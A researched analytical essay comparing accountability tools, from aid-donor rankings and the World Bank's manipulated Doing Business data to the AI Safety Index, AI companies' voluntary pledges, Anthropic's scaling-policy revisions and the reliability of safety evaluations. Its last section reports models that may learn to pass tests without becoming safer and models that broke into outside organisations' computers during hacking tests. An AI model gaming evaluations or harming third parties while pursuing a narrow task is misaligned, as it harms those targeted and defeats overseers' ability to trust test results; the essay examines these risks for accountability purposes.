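The results of citizen surveys were more mixed. In a 2015 review for the Swiss government, 71% of those interviewed said their council's performance had clearly improved since 2011. The share of Ghanaians who thought councillors often or always listened to ordinary people rose from 19% in 2012 to 30% in 2019. But satisfaction with councils' work fell from 54% in 2005 to 41.5% in 2019. Every district took part in the grant scheme, so the surveys had no comparison group, and we can't tell what people would have thought without the grants.

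Money may not have been the only reason districts worked so hard on their scores. The ministry published the results in national newspapers, and several district chiefs had to resign after low scores became public. When Kumasi, the country's second city, beat the capital, Accra, officials in Accra were embarrassed into trying harder. Janus concluded from his interviews that this public pressure could be as important as the grants.

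## Do public rankings improve conduct or only the score?

In Ghana, public embarrassment may have influenced district officials as much as the grants did. A public ranking relies almost entirely on embarrassment, so a bad grade affects only those who care about it or depend on somebody who does. Such rankings have covered aid donors and governments for years, and AI companies since about 2023.

### Grading the donors

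Publish What You Fund, a small British non-profit, produces the Aid Transparency Index, which grades aid agencies on how much they disclose about their aid. The 2020 edition tracked 47 donors on 35 indicators, and each edition takes hundreds of hours to compile (Weaver, 2020, *The promise – and pitfalls – of the Aid Transparency Index*).

In *A Race to the Top?*, Honig and Weaver (2019) tested whether the grades changed what donors did. Using data they compiled for 2006 to 2013, they compared donors' transparency before and after the index began to include them. They also interviewed more than 150 people. They found that the index influenced even powerful donors under some conditions. It worked mainly through officials inside the agencies, who absorbed professional norms about openness, learned how to publish better data and felt pressure from their peers.

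Publish What You Fund didn't choose donors at random, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The interviews make the finding more believable because they describe how the change came about. This was also an easy case for a ranking. The index measured disclosure, which was what Publish What You Fund wanted, so an agency could hardly raise its score without disclosing more.

The disclosure did not necessarily lead to better aid. Weaver thought the index deserved more support so that it could deliver the "real promise" of transparency, by which she meant better and more accountable aid. She treated this as a future goal even though she was writing on the website of Publish What You Fund, which had a strong interest in saying it had already been achieved.

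### Climbing the Doing Business table

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to start, run and close a small or medium-sized firm. It grew from five indicators and 133 countries in the 2004 edition to 12 indicators and 190 countries in the 2020 edition, according to *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group. One of the stated aims of Doing Business was to "motivate reforms through country benchmarking".

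Governments tried to climb the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. In May 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia's position, and Rwanda cited a Doing Business indicator in its national plan for reducing poverty, as the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group reports. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found from media coverage and data on regulation that the ranking had led governments to change their rules, although the Bank had no explicit mandate over business regulation. They also ran an experiment with professional investors, whose view of a country's prospects depended partly on its rank. Governments therefore had a financial reason to improve their rank, as well as pride. In India, several government bodies worked together to improve the country's position.

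These reforms changed actual rules, so the ranking affected more than the score. Evidence that they helped businesses is harder to find. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group started with 9,221 studies and kept 103 that dealt with relevant reforms and met its standards. It listed four findings about outcomes that several articles in leading journals supported, including one on the cost and paperwork of starting a firm. So some of the rules that Doing Business measured seem to matter. But studies of well-chosen reforms are weak evidence about reforms that governments picked as the quickest way to rise in the ranking.

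### Seven places for China

The ranking ended because people at the World Bank changed the data. The Bank hired a law firm to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

In autumn 2017 the Bank's leaders were asking member countries for more capital, and China was an important member. Chinese officials had complained for months that the country's rank of 78 didn't reflect its reforms. The new draft ranked China 85th. Its score had gone up, but countries ranked near it had improved more. One aide wrote to another, "I think I'm going to cry," when an early warning of the result reached the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim.

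Kim's aides, and then the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, discussed ways to improve the result with the people who produced the report.

| Option | China's rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the data as calculated | 85 | The team had already sent this version to the printer |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | Georgieva ruled it out for political reasons |
| Count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | Not given | Staff dropped it because it would also have raised competing countries |
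| Change three data points | 78 | The Bank published this version |

For the last option, a small group looked for figures that were reasonably open to question. One was the credit China received for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had one like it, so changing the credit wouldn't affect any other country's rank. The three changes together added less than one point to China's score, enough to move it up seven places.

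Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes, though they thought his aides were probably trying to produce the result he wanted. They concluded that Georgieva had pressured the team. She told Devex that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*).

In the 2020 edition of Doing Business, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would overtake Jordan as the most improved, after a check had confirmed that Jordan's data were correct. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that Doing Business measured. Most of the employees the investigators interviewed brought up this conflict of interest. Staff also refused to count three of Azerbaijan's reforms because a senior manager didn't believe in them, and the country fell off the list of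 top improvers. The manager maintained that this was the right decision.

Many of the people who made these changes knew it was wrong. They believed the orders about China came from the very top of the Bank, and they had few written rules to point to. Some were on short contracts and feared losing the right to live in the United States. The World Bank discontinued Doing Business in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). Romer, who had been responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* warning that the country rankings were easy to manipulate.

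The investigation covered improper changes to four countries' data, so it doesn't show that reforms elsewhere were fake. Machen and colleagues also didn't accuse Chinese officials of acting improperly by complaining. The false figures here came from the people producing the rankings, who needed the goodwill of the governments they ranked, whereas in Ghana and at Gavi false figures usually came from the people being assessed.

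### Nine companies and seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. The summary says that competition may reward profit over safety, and that the index is meant to counter this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

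The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. They arranged the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. The reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in every domain where they had relevant expertise. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

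Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud followed with 0.88 and 0.87, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The results table gives OpenAI a C, but the text beside it gives a C+, so a newspaper could have printed either grade. The slip is understandable because OpenAI's score was 0.02 below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

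### Documents, practices and outcomes

We can sort the indicators into three groups by what a company would have to do to score well. Document indicators cover what it publishes, signs or declares, such as a safety framework. Practice indicators cover what it does, such as letting outsiders test a model before release. Outcome indicators cover how its models behave and what harm they cause.

| Domain | Documents | Practices | Outcomes | All indicators | Best grade |
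|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 | B+ |
| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | B- |
| Risk assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | B- |
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | B |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 5 | 37 | |

A few indicators could go in either of two columns. Published safety research, for example, counts here as a practice because somebody had to do the research. But moving them wouldn't change the general picture. Only five indicators are outcomes, and four of those are results on standard tests. Only one indicator, the record of major safety incidents and how companies responded, deals directly with harm to people.

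Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall grade, however many indicators it has. Information sharing has ten, and existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, has four. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each existential safety indicator would count two and a half times as much as each one on information sharing. On the same assumption, documents and practices would each make up about 45% of the overall grade, and outcomes 9%.

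The institute says it chose indicators for which useful evidence exists. For example, it couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. Aid agencies similarly counted training sessions because the data were available.

### What a company could gain by publishing

DeepSeek scored 0.47. It has no published safety framework, and it discloses neither a description of how its models should behave nor its system prompts, which are the standing instructions that a company gives its model. Suppose that it published all of these, signed the voluntary agreements and answered the survey, and that reviewers then graded it as highly as Anthropic on information sharing and safety frameworks. It would go from D- to B+ in one domain and from F to B- in the other:

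(3.3 − 0.7)/6 + (2.7 − 0)/6 ≈ 0.88

DeepSeek's overall score would rise to about 1.35, roughly level with Meta in fourth place. This is an estimate because the published letter grades are rounded. DeepSeek could make most of this gain without running more tests or changing any model.

This is close to the most that paperwork could achieve, and reviewers probably wouldn't allow it, since they give little credit for a document just because it exists. xAI has a safety framework and got a D for it, partly because it isn't clear that anyone at the company has the authority to act on it. With a framework of that quality, DeepSeek would score about 1.07, still ahead of Z.ai.

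Companies can make easier gains in information sharing, where several indicators record only whether a company has signed an agreement or filled in a form. One records whether it answered the institute's own survey. Another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute lists that statement among its projects, so a company can improve its standing by endorsing the institute's own position.

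Publishing does have benefits. If a company releases its system prompts, outsiders can check them for the cause of strange behaviour. xAI began publishing its prompts after unauthorised changes led its chatbot, Grok, to censor political material and later to make racially charged statements. If a company describes how it intends a model to behave, researchers can compare that description with what the model does. Reviewers could criticise four companies for weakening their promises to pause development only because those promises were public.

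The survey also brought out facts that companies hadn't published. Meta and Google DeepMind used it to share details of their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had sometimes finished only after staff were using a model widely inside the company. No other company explained how outside testing related to internal use, and the institute criticised OpenAI for its answer. OpenAI still came top in risk assessment, but companies may become less frank if only those that answer frankly are criticised.

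### Have AI companies changed anything?

The survey is also the simplest test of whether companies care about the index. Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies a win for transparency in the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Eight companies received grades in that edition (Fortune, 2025). In summer 2026, five of nine answered. xAI had dropped out, and at least one company that hadn't answered in the winter now did. That is a fairly good response to a long voluntary questionnaire, but the number of companies answering isn't growing.

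Meta is the company most likely to have improved under pressure from the rankings. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, and it promised to publish a description of its models' intended behaviour. But reviewers linked its new attitude to a change in leadership. Meta may also have been responding to the law. The institute notes that Meta and four other companies published or updated frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. We can't tell how much of this would have happened without the rankings.

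Even the grades have not improved much. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, one rose, four fell and three stayed the same. The AI index therefore shows nothing like the inflation in Ghana, where almost every district soon passed. This reflects well on the graders but not on the index's influence. Some of the falls may reflect changes to the index, which added a reviewer and indicators on safety incidents and military use.

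Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in October 2023, provides a second test. It is the closest AI equivalent of the Aid Transparency Index because it covers only what developers disclose. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), transparency rose in 2024 and then fell in 2025. Changing the indicators or the companies graded can produce such swings, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that every company became more secretive. But the results give little reason to expect the Aid Transparency Index's success to repeat among AI companies. Aid agencies have few commercial secrets, but an AI developer may lose money by telling competitors how it trained a model.

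Other groups rate the companies too. SaferAI, a non-profit, ranks their safety frameworks, and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman has run the site AI Lab Watch. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its domains and AI Lab Watch's record of safety research for part of another, so agreement between its ratings and theirs is weaker confirmation than it seems.

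### Judgement instead of a formula

The institute's best answer to worries about gaming is that its experts judge the evidence instead of adding up points. It sets no fixed weights and asks reviewers to grade against absolute standards. A company can read the list of indicators but can't work out which will matter most. Clist saw a similar advantage in leaving an aid target vague.

The reviewers' comments suggest that this works at least some of the time, because they cover problems that a simple count would often have missed. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. They also lowered the grades of companies that did well on standard safety tests when lawsuits or news reports described serious harm.

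Absolute standards also avoid a problem that Doing Business had. China's rank fell although its score had improved, which gave its officials a grievance. A company that gets a C from the institute keeps it even if a competitor does better. But the institute publicises who has moved up or down, so companies will probably watch their rank anyway.

Expert judgement has drawbacks too. Not every reviewer graded every domain, and two experts may value the same policy differently. For some companies that disclosed very little, one reviewer might find nothing to assess, while another might note that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. Machen and colleagues advised the World Bank to consider releasing its underlying data so that outsiders could check the ranking. The institute publishes the evidence its reviewers saw, which allows much of that checking, but it keeps their individual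 grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C reflects broad agreement or an average of Bs and Ds.

The institute also has political aims. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and one of its indicators covers companies' stance on safety laws. It says it chose reviewers with no conflicts of interest. A company that opposes a bill because it is badly drafted might still suspect that it will lose marks. This differs from the World Bank's conflict of interest, because the institute has more reason to judge the companies harshly than to flatter them.

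The institute acknowledges other weaknesses. It can't verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that official reports are true. It often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, and it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a good safety culture. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs, and recommends them more for comparing how companies are governed than for choosing a product.

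### Do the grades predict safety?

No published study seems to have tested whether companies with better grades go on to cause less harm. Until one does, we can treat a C+ as a well-informed group's useful opinion of how one company's public record compares with another's, but not as a measurement of risk.

A basic test would compare grades from one edition with serious incidents over the following years. Someone other than the institute would have to record the incidents and adjust for how many people use each company's models, since a popular chatbot will appear in more lawsuits than an obscure one. The test would also have to leave out the current-harms grade, which already takes past incidents into account.

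Even then, the answer would be uncertain for a long time. Sabbi and Stroh compared Ghana's grant scores with its League Table across 216 districts. With only nine companies, even a correlation of 0.6 could plausibly be due to chance. The catastrophes that worry the reviewers most may also never appear in the data.

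## What happens to voluntary commitments when they become costly to keep?

A company can object that it never agreed to the criteria behind a poor grade in the AI Safety Index, but it can't say that about a promise it wrote itself. Aid donors made promises of this kind in 2005, when they signed the Paris Declaration and set targets for their own conduct as well as for the governments they funded.

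### One target in thirteen

Donors and recipient governments met only one of the 13 targets due in 2010, according to the OECD's final monitoring report, *Aid Effectiveness 2005-10* (2011). The figures came from 78 countries, which together received about three quarters of the world's core aid. The table shows some of the results.

| Promise for 2010 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical help that goes through co-ordinated programmes | 50% | 57% |
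| Aid with no duty to buy from the donor's own country | More than 89% | 86% |
| Aid to governments that uses their own financial systems | 55% | 48% |
| Aid to governments that appears in their budgets | 85% | 41% |
| Visits that donors make jointly | 40% | 19% |
| Separate offices that run donors' projects | 565 | 1,158 |
| Recipient countries with a sound development strategy | 75% | 37% |
| Recipient countries where both sides review each other's performance | 100% | 38% |

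The Center for Global Development described the one success as a promise by donors to talk more to each other. Donors had already passed that target by 2007 and then lost some of that progress, so the target was probably too easy. Koenders and Abdel-Malek (2011), in *Are We Ready to Meet Today's Development Challenges?*, called the overall evidence sobering, although they chaired the group responsible for the monitoring.

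The count of one target met out of 13 makes the result look worse than it was, because donors came close on two of the targets in the table. Recipient governments also made considerable progress. The share with a sound development strategy more than tripled in five years, though it still fell far short of the target.

Donors did worse where a promise required them to give up control. A donor that sends money through a recipient government's own accounts has to trust that government's officials. The OECD found that donors didn't consistently use these accounts more in countries whose financial systems had become more reliable. People in recipient countries often blamed restrictions from donors' headquarters. The burden of keeping a promise doesn't explain every failure, though. Visiting a ministry together should save everyone time, but donors made only 19% of their visits jointly.

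### When recipients miss their targets

Payment by results also requires donors to promise to withhold money when a recipient falls short. In the World Bank's *Results Based Financing in Education* (2019), Lee and Medina asked donor staff what they had done in that situation. About 60% had changed the indicators and 54% had withheld funds, so some must have done both. According to Dijkstra, the survey covered 46 people, 15 of whom also gave interviews. The percentages are of people rather than projects, so they don't show how often donors gave way.

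Lee and Medina also looked at finished projects, but only four of the World Bank's 51 results-based education projects had completion reports. In Bangladesh the Bank cancelled $8.3 million of a $100 million commitment because of unmet targets, and in Pakistan it cancelled $78 million of $222 million. Some interviewees said donors had moved cancelled money to another part of the same project. Lee and Medina found no substantial evidence of this, and it didn't happen in Bangladesh or Pakistan.

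Donors have understandable reasons to give way. They face the usual pressure to spend their budgets, and they know that withholding aid punishes the wrong people. When a ministry fails, poor children may go without textbooks. A government that knows the donor cares about those children has good reason to doubt the threat to withhold aid.

Some teams keep the target but relax the rules for proving they met it. In Uganda, a project team wanted teachers to use their training in class, so it asked for proof of four things, including meetings with a coach. The coaches often forgot to sign the log. The team kept checking all four requirements but paid out when the project met three. This sensibly solved a paperwork problem, but it also weakened the financial reason to hold the meetings.

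A lower target can still do some good. In Pakistan, an independent reviewer considered a team's justification for lowering its targets "thin", but found that the new targets had helped the project move forward and that conditions for learning had probably improved substantially.

### What AI companies promised

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

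Some of these promises are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | Where | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Report each major model's abilities and limits | White House | Whether the report exists and what it covers |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | White House | Whether the company has a scheme for this |
| Test models before release, partly with outside experts | White House | Published results, but rarely how thorough the tests were |
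| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | White House | Very little, unless a theft becomes public |
| Give priority to research on risks to society | White House | Published papers, but not the company's priorities |
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | Whether it exists and when it appeared |
| Stop if risks can't be kept within limits | Seoul | Very little, unless the company admits that it has reached a limit |

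Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company with excellent security would also score zero if it disclosed nothing, so the 11 zeros on model security don't show that those companies left their models unprotected. The other five must have averaged about 54% on this promise, close to the overall average, so the low figure mostly reflects companies that disclosed nothing. The study is good evidence that companies disclose little about a promise that outsiders can hardly check, but it can't show whether they keep such promises less often.

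The Seoul promises allow a rougher comparison. Seven of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index had signed them, and five of those had published a safety framework. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, had not, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. The two companies that hadn't signed, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had no framework. Nine companies is a small sample, and by then American and European laws gave some of them another reason to publish.

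Pledges to pause have fared worse. The institute found that four of the five companies with frameworks had weakened or dropped theirs. The fifth, xAI, had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about release, so the institute considered those thresholds effectively non-binding.

AI companies seem to have kept the checkable promise more often, but it was also easier to keep. Publishing a framework takes a few people some months, while a company that pauses could lose its place in the market. The Paris Declaration helps separate these explanations, because outsiders could check every target and donors still missed most of them. Making a promise easy to check may help people notice when it is broken, but it doesn't make the promise less demanding.

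### How the pledge to pause changed

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched dangerous model abilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Under the original policy, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't prepare the safeguards in time (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

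Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception for what competitors might do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, shows how that exception grew.

| Version | Basic promise | How competitors could change it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
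| October 2024 | The same | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | Keep the existing safeguards, with no general promise to pause | Anthropic will delay only under certain conditions |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes two conditions under which the company will delay, both concerning models that could greatly speed up the work of top research teams. The first is that Anthropic has such a model, or nearly has one, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and that its own are weaker. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily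 delay.

The policy contains no promise to delay in a close race where one serious competitor has weak safeguards. Yet Anthropic says it changed the policy to prepare for this situation. The condition about competitors is also hard to meet. If Anthropic has four rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. It also promised a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals it would grade itself on. But it moved one expensive requirement, protecting its models from theft by hostile states, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

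Other companies had already made their promises depend on what competitors did. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said its use of the safeguards in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Two months later, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that competitor. The Future of Life Institute counts Meta as the fourth company to have weakened its pledge.

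Conditional promises can work if every company expects the others to keep theirs. But one careless developer can release all the others from their promises at once.

### The companies' case

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on every developer. If one company stops development and the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

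Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 9.6%. If one company pauses and nothing else changes, it falls to 7.8%. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if the risk at each of the other four rises above about 2.5%, perhaps because they race harder or lose the benefit of the first company's research. If the company that pauses is unusually careful and has only a 1% risk, that threshold drops to about 2.25%.

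The argument is sound in principle, and stronger for a careful company than for a careless one. Whether it holds in practice depends on how much a company's presence makes its competitors safer, which nobody has measured.

Anthropic also says it wrote the early rules without knowing enough. When it published them in 2023, language models were mostly chatbots, and it left the safeguards for the most advanced future models largely undefined. It then found the danger thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

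Some of the stricter safeguards may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which considered it impossible at present to protect models from the most capable state attackers and thought doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed such measures, but they moved more slowly than it expected. The company says it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but rejected this because it would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

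Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to misjudge its own models, because admitting that one had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Donors face the same problem when they pay a ministry according to its own figures. Removing those consequences could make Anthropic more honest in its risk reports, though it also removes some of the company's reason to act on them.

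Anthropic had always said it might revise the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) notes that Anthropic specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He led the work on the new version and was giving his personal views, but the earlier versions support him on this point. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise.

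### The critics' case

Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many well-informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. A warning in a footnote protects a company from the charge that it broke its rules, but it does little for people who trusted the headline commitment. Some of them may have chosen to work there, or argued against stricter laws, because they believed the company would stop if it had to.

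The reviewers for the AI Safety Index complained of a "moving goalpost" and said the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies now planned to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers share strong concerns about advanced AI, so a different panel might have been less severe. But readers can compare the old and new policies to confirm that the pledges changed.

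A harder objection for Anthropic is that its main argument, that a company loses ground when it stops alone, wasn't new. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so it almost certainly knew this then, though it may have learned only later that governments would be slow to act. In October 2023 Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop the idea of such policies, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that companies were unlikely to adopt voluntary commitments universally. He supported the policies because they made a pause more likely, but he didn't think they could replace regulation.

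Williams and Freund add that a pause might have been useful even if competitors had ignored it. A company that gave up revenue because its own model was too dangerous would have warned governments far more convincingly than a risk report could, and might have pushed them to act. This benefit doesn't appear in the calculation with five companies, and it could be the most important one. But officials might have concluded instead that the company had fallen behind.

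Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing anything like Anthropic's new risk reports.

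### Learning or retreat?

A company that changes a rule will say it has learned something, whether it is improving a bad rule or escaping an inconvenient one. To compare the two cases, we can ask when the change came, who approved it and whether the old rule would have forced the company to do anything.

A change to a commitment is most convincing when it comes long before anyone knows whom the old rule will hurt. Donors who lower a target after a government has missed it fail this test. Anthropic's case is less clear. It says it changed its policy before reaching the higher safety levels and before the race it feared had arisen. But it also says some models had clearly approached its thresholds and it couldn't tell whether they had passed them. So by February 2026 it had a fairly good idea of how the old rules might soon burden it.

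Approval means more if it comes from someone who gains nothing from the change. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in *TIME*, the chief executive and the board approved the new version of the policy unanimously. This process is better than letting a product team rewrite its own rules, and consulting the trust provides some independence, but no outside body had to agree to the change.

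Anthropic's old policy required it to explain in writing how it had reduced a model's risks to an acceptable level if the model could fully replace one of its junior researchers. The new threshold is a model that could double the pace of AI progress compared with 2018 to 2024. A model between the two thresholds, able to do the junior researcher's job but not to double the pace of progress, would have required a written case under the old policy but would not meet the new threshold. Anthropic's risk reports may include some of the same information, but the company no longer promises to make that case.

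Some of Anthropic's earlier changes look more like learning. In October 2024 it stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for models that reached a certain level of ability to survive and copy themselves without human help. It had chosen that level partly to have a threshold while it studied the threats, and later decided that the danger didn't justify the safeguards. That reason concerns the risk itself, and other researchers can examine it. A competitor's behaviour is a different kind of reason, because it doesn't make a dangerous model any safer.

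In the same revision, Anthropic allowed up to six months of improvements to a model to accumulate between full rounds of testing, up from three. It had found that the shorter schedule led teams to favour frequent tests over more thorough ones. This is a good example of effort displacement inside an AI company, as the multitask model would have predicted. The change also made things easier for the company, so its explanation would be more convincing if outsiders could confirm that the later tests were more thorough.

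The best evidence that the old policy had some effect on Anthropic's behavior comes from May 2025, when the company applied the stricter safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic had put considerable effort into developing these safeguards, which included systems that block dangerous questions and answers, and it later described their cost as reasonable. This shows that the company would accept some expense to keep a promise, but not that it would have accepted the much larger cost of a pause.

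Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026. It publishes a list of changes with each version, so outsiders can apply the same three tests to every revision. But they can no longer find out whether Anthropic would have kept its original general promise to pause, because it withdrew the promise before it had to choose whether to keep it. The donors in Paris left most of their targets in place until 2010, so everyone could see that they had missed them.

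## Do safety evaluations still measure risk once decisions depend on them?

Most of the remaining promises in AI companies' safety frameworks depend on test results. A company may have to add safeguards or delay a release after a worrying result, so it has a financial interest in its scores, much as a clinic paid by results has an interest in its patient count.

This could distort the scores in two ways. Staff could choose convenient tests or interpret the results generously, as people in aid sometimes did. The model could also learn to do well on a test without becoming any safer, because developers train it by rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour. This can happen even if everyone at the company wants an honest answer.

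### How a test result becomes a release

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the usual order. For hacking, Google describes how someone could use the model to do harm, assesses the model against a "critical capability level", explains how testers tried to bring out its abilities, covers outside testing and draws a conclusion. A company makes most of the choices in this process.

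| Step | Who usually decides | What commercial pressure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Name a threat | The company, sometimes from a list in law | Leave out harms that would be expensive to prevent |
| Choose a test | The company's testing staff, sometimes with outsiders | Favour cheap, quick tests, or make little effort to bring out what the model can do |
| Set a threshold | Senior managers | Place it beyond the next model's reach, or move it |
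| Interpret the result | Safety staff and managers | Treat an ambiguous result as reassuring |
| Release the model | Senior managers | Fix the launch date first and fit the safety work around it |

The right-hand column lists opportunities, and a company may take none of them. Some of this discretion is also hard to avoid, because a model rarely shows everything it can do at the first attempt. Testers have to give it suitable tools, enough time and good instructions. If they make only a half-hearted effort, the company can truthfully report a low score.

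Thresholds are easier for outsiders to watch because companies publish them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic then judged for itself whether its models had crossed them.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigates their risks, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in 2026. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both organisations had access to private evidence, yet they disagreed about a threshold that was supposed to settle the matter.

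People can disagree in a similar way about what a test result means. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. A mistake by an outside contractor had connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of this mistake rather than as evidence that the models had bad goals. It later retreated from that position. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

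*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and the letter is one of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The same events supported both accounts, and Congress first received the one that suited the company. This is a documented case of a generous reading, though of an incident rather than a decision to release a model.

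Outsiders usually learn the results of safety evaluations too late to affect a release. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and published its account of the model's safety the same day. Outside testers had already examined the model, but nobody else could read Google's reasoning and object before people began using it.

### What the law requires

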